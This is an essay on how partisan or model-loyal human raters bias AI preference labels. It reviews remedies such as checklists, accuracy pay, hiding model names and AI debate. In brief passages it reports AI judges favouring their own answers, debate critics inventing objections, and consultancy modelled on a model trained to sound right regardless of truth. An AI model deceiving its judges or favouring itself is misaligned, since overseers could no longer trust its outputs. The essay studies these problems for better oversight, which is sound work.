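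The largest comparison of such instructions comes from a task that is quite far from preference labelling. Participants play the selection committee of an honour society and accept or reject 64 fictional students, using two grade averages, an interview score and a recommendation. Half the students are slightly better qualified, so each decision has a correct answer. Each application also has a photo, and people tend to set a lower bar for attractive students. Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, invited other researchers to submit remedies and tested 30 of them. These are some of the results from the first round, which had about 11,000 participants:

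| Remedy | Correct decisions | Sensitivity (d′) | How much lower the bar (c) was for attractive students |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Instructions like those a judge gives a jury | 67.2% | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Warning that they would have to justify a decision | 66.6% | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Exercise that taught the criteria | 74.6% | 1.67 | 0.03 |
| A fixed rule for deciding | 79.5% | 1.83 | 0.04 |

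The jury instructions, the warning and a lesson on how people overlook their own biases had no significant effect on either measure. Telling participants how orchestras audition musicians behind a screen, then inviting them to cover the irrelevant information with a hand, also made no significant difference. Roy and colleagues didn't check whether people followed the instructions, so many may not have.

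The contest did not allow remedies to mention attractiveness, which may partly explain why so many failed. *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (2018) used the same kind of task in seven studies with more than 7,000 participants. Asking people to avoid one named bias reduced it slightly (r = 0.095), but barely affected a second bias that the instructions didn't mention (r = 0.006). Warning people about bias in general, or about many biases at once, did not help consistently. If this also applies to raters, a warning about political slant won't do much to reduce bias from loyalty to ChatGPT.

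A concrete plan may work better than a warning. Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022), in *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, tested six remedies in two experiments with about 6,300 participants. Planning to ignore an applicant's face reduced favouritism by about 0.2 standard deviations in both experiments, but it didn't make people better at telling strong applicants from weak ones. Making them wait four seconds before answering led to more correct decisions but didn't reduce favouritism. In terms of the steps in judging an error, the plan seems to have changed the standard people applied, while the delay probably gave them time to look properly.

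Writing down the criteria in advance and explaining why they mattered changed neither measure. Other participants had most often ranked this remedy as the best, and fewer than 1 per cent of them picked out the two that worked. A developer who chooses instructions because they sound sensible could easily choose ones that don't work.

### Guidelines and checklists

The two most effective remedies in the table gave people criteria or a rule to apply. In Roy and colleagues' later rounds, the four best remedies from the contest also worked when the irrelevant information was an applicant's political affiliation, which is closer to the case of raters who favour a side. But criteria can reduce favouritism and still make decisions less accurate. In the second round, one exercise that supplied criteria nearly eliminated the difference between the standards applied to attractive and unattractive students,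 but only 64.5 per cent of decisions were correct, compared with 67.8 per cent without any remedy.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguished prescriptive guidelines, which set one standard for all raters, from descriptive ones, which encourage raters to give their own views. In their experiment on hate speech, raters with detailed prescriptive guidelines agreed with one another far more than raters who gave their own opinions. Later work on what Xu and colleagues call human label variation has strengthened the case for keeping sincere disagreements in the data instead of writing rules to remove them.

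A developer therefore has to decide what a label is for. A prescriptive rule makes sense for checking whether a date is wrong, because a rater's politics shouldn't matter. But if the developer wants to know whether readers find an answer respectful, a strict rule may only teach raters to repeat the developer's opinion. Many preference tasks ask for a single verdict on both accuracy and respectfulness, so a rater can follow the rule about dates and still choose the answer she agrees with.

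Even "mark factual errors" leaves a lot to the rater. Suppose an answer opposing rent control states that a city adopted it in 1994, that new building fell by 15 per cent over the next five years, that this fall shows rent control causes shortages, and that most economists agree. A developer could turn the instruction into a checklist:

1. List every claim about a date, a number, a cause or what experts think.
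2. Look up each one in official records or published research.
3. Mark a date as wrong if the year is different, and a number as wrong if it is off by more than a tenth.
4. Call an error serious if the answer's conclusion depends on it.

| Claim | What the checklist settles | What the rater still decides |
|---|---|---|
| The city adopted rent control in 1994 | It is wrong if the records give another year | Whether to use the year the law passed or the year it took effect |
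| Building fell by 15 per cent | It is wrong if the true fall was below 13.5 or above 16.5 per cent | Whether to count permits or finished homes |
| The fall shows that rent control causes shortages | She must look for evidence | Whether the evidence rules out other causes, such as a recession |
| Most economists agree | She must look for a survey | Which survey to trust and whether its question was close enough |

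The checklist should help most with looking for errors, because she has to check every claim in both answers. It also limits how lenient she can be about dates and numbers. It helps much less with claims about causes and expert opinion, where a supporter of rent control can easily find a reason to reject the claim and an opponent can find a reason to accept it. The fourth rule leaves her to decide what the conclusion depends on. The list contains only what the answer includes, so she will never mark a missing fact, such as what happened to the tenants' rents.

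Written rules also don't help if raters don't understand them. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, participants missed most of the errors that depended on the rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21 per cent of participants correctly judged one accurate figure, which looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Practice may help a little. In Roy and colleagues' second round, 32 practice decisions with feedback raised accuracy from 67.8 to 69.2 per cent but didn't reduce favouritism.

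The form can also discourage raters from reporting errors. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one of the AI's figures. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, than those who only had to click "incorrect". A checklist that demands a source for every reported error could have the same effect. Raters might leave even more errors unreported when they favour the model, since they have less reason to do the extra work. The developer could avoid this by asking raters for a source whether they accept or reject a claim.

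Changing the question is easier than writing a checklist, but there is only weak evidence that it makes labels less partisan. Participants in the PARETO study rated one-sided answers for their own side about as fair as balanced ones, so asking about fairness didn't make them impartial. Stray and colleagues also found that each side gave its highest ratings to answers written for it, whichever question was asked. Asking "Which answer is fairer?" may therefore produce much the same partisan labels as asking "Which answer is better?"

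### Paying for correct answers

Some raters may know that their side is wrong and not want to admit it. Surveys have the same problem, since people may answer a question about the economy in their party's favour even when they know better. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* by paying some Americans for correct answers to factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually differ. The payments reduced the gap between the parties by about 60 per cent, or by about 80 per cent when the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know".

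Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, asked about economic conditions and also found that paying for accuracy narrowed partisan gaps. They concluded that survey answers mix what partisans know with what they would like to be true. In both studies, much of the apparent disagreement about facts came from what people chose to report. The effect of paying for "don't know" answers suggests that some of the rest came from unsure partisans guessing in their party's favour.

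A simple calculation shows which errors payment is likely to recover. Suppose a developer pays a bonus b whenever a rater's verdict on a claim matches the answer key, and protecting her favourite model is worth s to her. If she thinks the claim is wrong with probability p, she expects to earn pb by reporting an error and (1 − p)b by staying quiet. She reports it when the difference is greater than s:

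b(2p − 1) > s

A rater who is offered a 50-cent bonus for accuracy and values loyalty to her side at 30 cents reports an error only if she is more than 80 per cent sure of it. Payment therefore gets her to report obvious errors she was hiding, but not errors she is unsure about or sincerely believes are correct. A partisan gap that remains after payment could come from sincere belief, uncertainty or too small a bonus.

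In the emissions study, by contrast, money made little difference. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants an extra £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10 per cent. Those participants rejected slightly more figures, including correct ones, but were no more accurate. If most participants had knowingly let errors through, the bonus should have made them report more errors, so this is some evidence that they did not notice them. The result could also mean that the task was too hard or the bonus too small, as the researchers acknowledge. An average participant had a one in ten chance of winning the bonus, so it was worth about 7.5 pence on top of a basic payment of £1.95.

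Axt and colleagues used a similar competition in the honour society task, with a $5 donation to charity for each participant in the top tenth, but it reduced neither errors nor favouritism. Because both studies used competitions, neither shows what would happen if a developer paid for each correct verdict. The emissions result is an average across all participants, so it doesn't show whether money narrowed the gap between AI enthusiasts and sceptics.

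The type of task probably matters too. Axt and To concluded that financial rewards can help when the right behaviour is clear and people would otherwise make little effort, but often fail when people are already trying or don't know how to do better. A partisan who knows that unemployment rose only has to admit it, but a rater who misunderstands the rules for counting emissions can't improve by being more honest. Payment should therefore help most with reporting, and perhaps with looking, since a rater who skips paragraphs can choose to read them.

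To pay raters for accuracy, a developer also needs to know the correct answers. It can plant errors and pay raters for finding them, but the question of which of two responses is better usually has no correct answer. Paying raters for agreeing with the majority would be a poor substitute. If 70 per cent of a panel supports model A, a supporter of B earns more by predicting the majority's choice than by giving her own, and the labels then exaggerate A's lead.

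### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

A developer could ask a rater to find fault with the answer she prefers, instead of asking her to be neutral. The best-known evidence for this comes from bargaining experiments. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave pairs of participants the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One participant in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. They predicted what the judge would award, then tried to settle before legal costs reduced what each could take home.

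Both sides had read the same file, but participants playing the rider predicted awards about $22,000 higher on average than those playing the driver. The researchers told another group about this bias and asked them to list the weaknesses of their own case before they negotiated. In that group, the gap was about $5,000, and 4 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent in the first group.

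The wording of the exercise seems to matter a great deal. In related experiments, telling people about the bias without asking them to list their own side's weaknesses didn't bring their predictions closer together, and neither did asking them to write the most convincing essay they could for the other side. Perhaps people can write a good essay for an opponent without doubting their own case, as debaters do. It is harder to list the weaknesses of one's own side without finding something wrong with it.

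A rater who prefers answer A could list its three worst faults before she makes her final choice. She would then have to search an answer that she might otherwise skim. The task might also change what she counts as an error, since she could list a claim she would normally excuse. A developer should ask for faults in both answers, because raters who criticised only their favourite might become biased against it.

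However, the bargaining experiment is very different from preference labelling. The participants had received their side at random only shortly before, and failing to settle cost them money. They were also predicting what a neutral judge would do, so they had a reason to take the weaknesses in their case seriously. A contractor with 200 pairs to compare may fill the boxes with trivial faults, especially if nobody reads them. Someone who has supported a model for years may do the same, or may list real faults and then decide that none of them matters.

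### Guidelines that favour a side

So far this section has assumed that the developer wants impartial labels, but its guidelines can also favour one side. In February 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, the maker of Grok, had used internal training documents to tell its raters to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Such a rule covers the faults of only one side, so a rater who follows it will look harder for problems in left-leaning answers, whatever her own politics. This is true even if the company sincerely sees the rule as a correction for a model that leans left.

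The formula for partisan asymmetry would not detect this, because extra errors cancel out when both camps count them. If the guidelines also make the two camps agree more, the asymmetry may shrink while the labels become more one-sided. High agreement between raters shows that they applied the same standard, but that standard may not be neutral.

The effect of xAI's guidelines on Grok is unclear. PARETO found that Grok had almost no political lean on average, but leaned different ways on different issues. Stray and colleagues report that Grok's answers appealed more to the liberal side on abortion and universal basic income, and more to the conservative side on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The study tested only the finished model, so it can't separate the effect of the tutors' labels from that of the training text or the instructions xAI gives Grok.

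Other developers have published standards for political neutrality, partly under pressure from the US government, which in July 2025 required "ideologically neutral" AI from its contractors. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares how fully the model responds to matching requests from the left and the right. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists faults to look for, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side of an issue. AI graders apply these standards to a model's answers, so the standards don't show what either company tells its human raters.

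Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for leaving out human judgements, for not rigorously defining terms such as "bias" and "balance", and for treating politics as a single line from left to right. In their data, people's views on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to their position on that line. A guideline that balances Democrats against Republicans could therefore still favour one side of the death penalty debate.

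Despite these problems, a rule against covering only one side can apply whichever side an answer takes. PARETO's one-sided answers on school vouchers would break it whether they argued for vouchers or against them. By contrast, a rule against "woke ideology" would give a rater no reason to mark down an equally one-sided answer from the right.

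## What hiding the model's name changes

Instructions and pay are meant to change how raters treat an answer they know comes from their side. A developer can also try to keep raters from knowing which model wrote each answer, which is called blinding. This should help most with raters who are loyal to a model or have a stake in it. It does little about raters who agree with what an answer argues, since PARETO found partisan gaps in approval with the names hidden.

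### Swapping the labels

To find out how much a name matters, researchers can show the same two texts to three randomly chosen groups. One group sees no names, another sees the true names, and the third sees the names swapped. Because all three groups read the same texts, any difference between their ratings that is too large to be chance must come from the names.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, did this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people each compared the two versions of five exercises and, for each exercise, chose the version that better matched the style. The group without labels saw no mention of AI.

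*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier, similar test on more everyday writing. Online workers made 16,200 judgements comparing human texts with ones by ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. The table shows how often people in each study chose the AI's text.

| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary styles (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
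| Rephrased encyclopedia entries (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasive paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

People chose the AI's text slightly more than half the time without labels, less often when they knew an AI had written it, and most often when they thought a human had. In the literary study, the Bradley–Terry formula converts 61.5 per cent into a score lead of 0.47 and 47.8 per cent into a deficit of 0.09, a swing of 0.56. Swapping the labels takes the human label from one text and gives it to the other, so the label accounts for about half of that swing, or 0.28.

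It is unclear why the effect was more than twice as large in the earlier study. Two summaries of the same article may be so alike that readers have little except the label to go on, whereas Queneau and GPT-4 often wrote very different passages. But Haverals and Martin put Queneau's name in the human label, and his fame should have made their effect larger. They repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found the same pattern, but only with AI models as the judges, so some of the 13.7 points may come from respect for a famous author.

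Labels may also affect how carefully people read. Participants without labels took 115.7 seconds to decide, compared with about 90 seconds for those with labels. They may have read more closely because they had no name to rely on, or found the choice harder.

One exercise was a lipogram, a text that must avoid a certain letter, in this case "e", so anyone could check whether it followed the rule. The human version never used the letter, and GPT-4's used it nine times. When GPT-4's version was correctly labelled, 12 of 31 people chose it. When it was labelled as human, 6 of 33 did, so the label that helped AI texts elsewhere didn't help this one. The groups are small enough that the drop could be chance, and this was one passage out of 30. But the result fits the idea that a name matters less when a mistake is easy to verify. If that's right, names may also matter less when AI answers contain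 wrong dates.

### A name can help with one camp and hurt with the other

These experiments show that names can change which text people choose. They don't show that a rater's own loyalty determines which label they favour, because neither has separate results for people who like AI and people who distrust it. On average, participants favoured text labelled as human-written, which could reflect a prejudice that nearly everyone shares. Both studies also compared humans with AI, and people may feel much less strongly about a choice between Claude and ChatGPT.

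Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs affect how they react to a label. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI label made paintings seem less creative, especially to people who think creativity is uniquely human.

To test loyalty between two models, researchers would have to swap the names for each camp separately. Here are some invented results for a single answer, X, compared with the same rival answer each time:

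| | Choose X when it has model A's name | Choose X when it has model B's name | Effect of A's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters | 62% | 48% | +14 points |
| B's supporters | 46% | 58% | −12 points |
| Both camps together | 54% | 53% | +1 point |

Someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that names hardly matter, although the two camps' reactions differ by 26 points. A large average effect could also be mistaken for a partisan one. If A's name added ten points in both camps, the average effect would be large, but the partisan difference would be zero because the bias would come from A's general reputation.

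### Party names on political statements

The closest test of how names affect political labelling comes from research on election manifestos, where political scientists pay coders to read statements and record the position each one takes. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements each about immigration. They attached party names at random and left some statements without one.

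Coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration if it carried the Greens' name. The names of mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect. The coders seemed to rely on party names mainly when a statement was ambiguous, much as the readers of near-identical summaries may have relied on the word "human".

According to the paper's abstract, coders were less likely to call a statement anti-immigration when it carried the name of a populist radical right party, the reverse of what the party's reputation suggests. The statements may have seemed mild for such a party, or the abstract may contain an error. Vallejo Vera and Driggers, in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated the experiment with AI models and found that party names affected the models' labels too.

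The task is closer to preference labelling than judging literary style is, because the coders were paid to annotate political text. But they judged what each statement meant, not whether it was good or correct, and they read the statements one at a time. The experiment also tested what coders believed about the parties, not which party they supported. A Green voter and a conservative may both expect the Greens to favour immigration, so both could make the same mistake.

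### How raters recognise the source

Hiding a model's name only works if raters can't identify the model from its answers. Sometimes an answer mentions the company that trained the model. A developer can delete that sentence, but frequent bullet points, a recurring phrase or a familiar way of declining requests is harder to remove. An opinion can also be a clue if raters think one company's models lean left.

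Participants in the study by Zhu and colleagues were poor at telling human and AI texts apart without labels. They were wrong about half the time for rephrased entries and persuasive paragraphs, and 43.1 per cent of the time for summaries. But in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 language researchers who had experience with AI text were right 87.6 per cent of the time on average across 16 datasets in nine languages. They noticed that AI texts had tidier formatting, fewer concrete details and less variety in length and tone.

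Accuracy ranged from about 50 per cent for Arabic tweets and Vietnamese encyclopedia entries to 100 per cent for some news articles. The experts generally did better with a pair of texts than with a single one and, unfortunately, preference labelling nearly always uses pairs. When the researchers instructed the models to avoid the telltale habits, average accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because telling one AI model from another is probably harder than telling AI from human writing.

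Still, the contrast between the two groups suggests that blinding works best on raters who are least likely to favour one model. A daily user of ChatGPT is more likely than a newcomer to be loyal to it and to recognise its style even when its name is hidden.

A simple model shows what this does to the labels. Suppose a devoted supporter of model A always votes for whichever answer she thinks is A's, and she is right with probability *a*. A then wins a share *a* of her votes and loses 1 − *a*, so its lead is

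*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1

With names visible, *a* is 1 and A's lead is 100 points. If she can only guess at random, *a* is 0.5 and the lead disappears, though her votes are still worthless because they ignore quality. If she could recognise A as well as the experts recognised AI text, the lead would be about 75 points, so hiding the names would remove only a quarter of her bias.

Among the experts too, recognising the human text seemed to go with preferring it. Most of them usually preferred the human text on Chinese essays and questions, where they almost always knew which one it was. They preferred AI text at least two-thirds of the time on Arabic tweets and on Russian and Arabic summaries, where they were less sure. Wang and colleagues suspect a bias towards fellow humans. But the kinds of text differed, and the human essays may have been both easier to recognise and better written.

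AI judges can also favour their own answers when names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that when eight models ranked unnamed medical answers, they placed their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

Developers can remove some clues to which model wrote an answer by stripping out formatting or having another model rewrite both answers in one style. But if users will see the formatting, raters who don't see it are judging a different product. Rewriting can also add or remove errors. Neither method can hide that an answer argues for rent control without removing the argument.

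### Guessing the source from one's own liking

Raters who can't recognise a source may still form a belief about it, perhaps based on how much they like the text. Chen and colleagues studied this with data from an online test in which 11,123 people said whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. AI had made 26 of them. Participants then named their favourite picture.

People said a human had made their favourite picture 76.6 per cent of the time, while other people said so about the same pictures 54.6 per cent of the time. After adjusting for how human each picture looked to everyone and how often each person answered "human", the difference was 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same whether a human or an AI had made the favourite, so it didn't come from people correctly recognising good human art.

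The difference was 24.8 points among people with the lowest opinion of AI art and 16.6 points among those with the highest. In the most hostile group, 80 per cent of those who chose an AI picture as their favourite thought a human had made it, although this group was the most accurate overall. In signal detection terms, people mainly needed less evidence to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite (c fell by 0.66), while their ability to tell human from AI pictures changed much less (d′ rose by 0.16).

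These people chose a favourite after making all their guesses, so they might have picked from the pictures they already believed were human. The researchers therefore also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems and guessed whether a human or an AI wrote each one only after rating it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of quality made a guess of "human" 11.5 percentage points more likely. The ratings were a poor clue to authorship, because people rated the AI's poems higher on average, at 5.30 compared with 4.18 for the human ones.

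Even this order of questions doesn't establish the direction of cause. A reader may suspect while reading that a person wrote the poem, and enjoy it more for that reason, before she answers any questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the influence could run in either direction, or both.

If loyal raters behave similarly, a Claude supporter may assume that the unnamed answers she likes came from Claude and that those in which she spots errors came from ChatGPT. She would then think the evidence supports her loyalty, even if her labels were fair. But art and poetry are matters of taste, the picture test's participants were readers of one blog, and nobody in either study was choosing between two AI models.

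### Checking whether blinding worked

A developer can ask raters which model they think wrote each answer and check how often they guess correctly. It should ask after the rater records her preference, since asking earlier may make her think about the source. Zhu and colleagues asked their unlabelled group to guess first, which may have affected the preferences that followed. Even if the question comes after the first preference, raters will expect it next time, so it is safer to save the guesses for a final batch of answers. The form should also include a "no idea" option.

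Comparing labels according to which model raters think wrote each answer can mislead. Suppose A's supporters judge 100 pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer. They choose A's answer 50 times, purely on merit, and then guess that their chosen answer was A's in 70 per cent of cases. The comparison would show them preferring the answer they believed was A's 70 per cent of the time, even though that belief played no part in their choices.

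| | Chose A's answer | Chose B's answer | Share choosing A's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed the source correctly | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Guessed wrongly | 15 | 35 | 30% |

Supporters guessed that an answer was A's because they liked it. They did not recognise A's answer, since only 50 of the 100 guesses were correct. The table would be the same if they had liked an answer because they guessed it was A's, so a large gap between the rows is not enough to show that loyalty biased the labels.

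The share of correct guesses is more informative. If it is close to half, loyalty to a hidden name can't have given A much of an advantage, whatever the raters believed. The developer could also show the names to a random half of the raters and compare the gap between the two camps when the names are shown and when they are hidden.

| Gap between camps with names hidden | Gap with names shown | Guesses | Most likely explanation |
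|---|---|---|---|
| None | Large | Near chance | Names cause the gap, and hiding them removes it |
| Large | About the same | Mostly correct | Raters may recognise the models, so blinding may have failed |
| Large | About the same | Near chance | Raters react to opinions or style, not to the source |
| None | None | Either | Loyalty makes little difference to these raters |

The second row is the hardest to interpret because raters who recognise a model may still prefer its answers for their content. The gap would then remain even if they didn't know which model wrote them.

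### When raters learn the names

Some public leaderboards hide the models' names only until a person has voted, so it matters whether learning the source late is better than learning it early. An earlier experiment addressed this question using the same motorcycle lawsuit that Babcock and colleagues used in 1997.

In that experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony. Some learned before reading it whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver. Others learned their side only after they had read the testimony, predicted the judge's award and said what settlement would be fair. Everyone had the same information by the time they negotiated. The reasoning, as Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, is that it is easier for people to process information in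 a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

When participants learned their side first, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it last. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the researchers accounted for how differently the two sides saw the case. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Among the steps in judging an error, this points to reading and weighing the evidence rather than a final decision to support one's own side.

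For labelling, this means raters should read both answers, record the errors they find and choose the answer they prefer before they see any names. Hiding the names only on the final voting screen would be too late. The comparison with labelling isn't perfect, because a loyal rater already favours one model when she starts work and learns only which answer came from it.

Raters who first judge an output blind can still change their judgement when they learn which model produced it. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which people rated an image blind, then lowered their rating after learning that an AI had made it. A developer should therefore lock each label before revealing the models' names, or store the revised label separately.

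Revealing the names also teaches raters to recognise the models. The experts in the study by Wang and colleagues became more confident and more accurate after seeing a few examples with the correct source. A leaderboard voter sees the names after every vote, so hiding them beforehand may be much less effective by her hundredth vote. With paid raters, the developer can avoid this by withholding the names until the whole job is finished.

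### What clinical trials found

Medicine has decades of experience with blinding, but its evidence seems contradictory. An assessor in a clinical trial often has to judge whether a patient has improved. If she knows who received the new treatment and hopes it works, she may see more improvement in those patients.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials in which both a blinded and an unblinded assessor had judged the outcomes. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit by 36 per cent, measured as an odds ratio. But the MetaBLIND study by Moustgaard and colleagues (2020), which covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses, found no average difference between trials with and without blinding. For outcomes that depended on an assessor's judgement, the ratio between the two kinds of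 trial was 1.01, where 1 means no difference, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.86 to 1.18. Hróbjartsson and colleagues' result, 0.64 on the same scale, falls outside that range, so imprecision in MetaBLIND is unlikely to explain the whole conflict.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared assessors within the same trial, so the treatment and patients were the same and the main difference was what the assessor knew. MetaBLIND compared trials that reported blinding with trials that didn't. Trials without blinding may also have used different doses, treated sicker patients or been run less carefully, and these differences can hide a bias or look like one. Blinding may also have failed in some trials that reported it, for example because side effects revealed who was taking the drug, which would make the two kinds of trial look more alike than they should.

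However, the 21 trials were unusual. Researchers rarely pay for two sets of assessors, and those who do may have chosen outcomes they already suspected were easy to bias. The 36 per cent is probably good evidence that knowing the treatment can distort a judgement, but a poor estimate of the size of the distortion in a typical trial.

A developer who compares a leaderboard that hides names with another that shows them repeats MetaBLIND's problem, because the two sites attract different voters and prompts. Showing the same pairs with and without names to randomly chosen raters is much closer to what Hróbjartsson and colleagues did. Even then, the developer should look at each model's supporters separately. Trial assessors mostly hope for the same result, so their biases add up, but the opposing biases of rival models' supporters can cancel out and leave an average close to zero.

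## Judging two models that argue opposite sides

A rater can miss an error even when she doesn't know who wrote the answer, and a second model can help by pointing it out. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person decides which answer is right. This kind of judging is the most similar to what the students did when they watched the 1951 football film, because each model has a side and the judge may already favour one of them, although nobody argued over the tackles while the students watched.

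### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two models each state an answer, then take turns making short statements until a judge picks the winner. Training rewards each model for winning. In one example, the first model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the second recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until the first model says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport herself, because each model has a reason to raise whatever hurts the other's case.

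The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues worried that this might fail if judges believe whatever they want to hear. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased, then checking whether debate changes that bias. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) gives some reason for concern. It found that in debates between people, readers' political and religious beliefs mattered more than the debaters' use of language.

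Debate should help most with the looking and noticing steps of judging an error. If an answer in favour of rent control gives the wrong year for a housing law, the opposing model can quote the mistake and correct it, so even a rater who skimmed that paragraph will hear about it. She can still decide that the mistake is trivial, and she may believe a false accusation against the side she dislikes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used AI judges, reports that critics invented objections at rates of 3 to 10.7 per cent on programming problems.

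Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for an assigned answer. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 per cent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Their human debaters, mostly from a university debating team, argued about science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, the judges' accuracy did not differ between the two methods.

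In 91 per cent of the debates, these judges started with no clear preference, giving each answer a probability of between 45 and 55 per cent. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the debate too early, either after one round or immediately after changing her mind. This mistake could be worse among partisans, who might stop as soon as their side was ahead. It is probably safer to fix the number of rounds, as the next two studies did.

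### Judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, selected judges from a survey of 650 people in the US. They chose 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, for example that pregnant women with the virus have a higher risk of severe illness. They gave a first answer, read and responded to three rounds of argument by GPT-4o, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy.

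| | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The gap between the two groups barely changed, from 2.2 points before the debates to 2.1 points afterwards. Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most because they compare it with consultancy. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, while the difference for sceptics was 4.7 points and not significant. These differences are unequal because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

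The comparison with consultancy is also less fair than it looks. The consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges therefore also had more practice. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancy sessions, but they may have been better at learning from an argument.

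Believers and sceptics started out almost equally accurate, which is surprising. Perhaps many of the claims had little to do with what divides them, or perhaps the two camps made opposite mistakes, which would not show in overall accuracy. Suppose the truth favours the mainstream camp on half the claims and the sceptics on the other half. If each camp is right about 90 per cent of the claims where the truth favours it and 50 per cent of the rest, both score 70 per cent overall, but the double subtraction gives (90 − 50) − (50 − 90) = 80 points. If both camps are right about 70 per cent of each kind, they get the same overall score, but the asymmetry is zero. Rahman and colleagues did not break accuracy down by which camp the truth favoured, so their results fit either case.

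### When the consultant agrees with the judge

The researchers recorded whether the consultant argued for the judge's own first answer. This seems to directly test whether people catch fewer errors when they agree with the speaker. In the table below, a judge counts as rejecting a consultant if her final answer is the opposite of the one it argued for. Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are calculated from the percentages.

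| | Wrong consultants rejected | Correct consultants rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant agreed with the judge's first answer | 18.9% | 10.4% | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| Consultant disagreed with it | 49.3% | 25.3% | 0.65 | 0.34 |

Judges caught far fewer errors by consultants who agreed with them, but they also rejected those consultants less often when the consultants were right. If we treat every session as independent, the difference in criterion (c) is about five times its standard error, and the difference in sensitivity (d′) is only about as large as its standard error. This looks like the leniency that football fans showed in the offside experiments.

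Sorting the sessions by the judge's first answer creates much of this pattern. When a wrong consultant agrees with the judge, her first answer was also wrong, and she can catch the error only by changing her mind. When a wrong consultant disagrees with her, her first answer was right, and she only has to keep it. A judge who ignored the consultant would therefore catch none of the errors in the top row and all of those in the bottom row, without favouring anyone. Judges who started with the right answer may also have known more about the claim.

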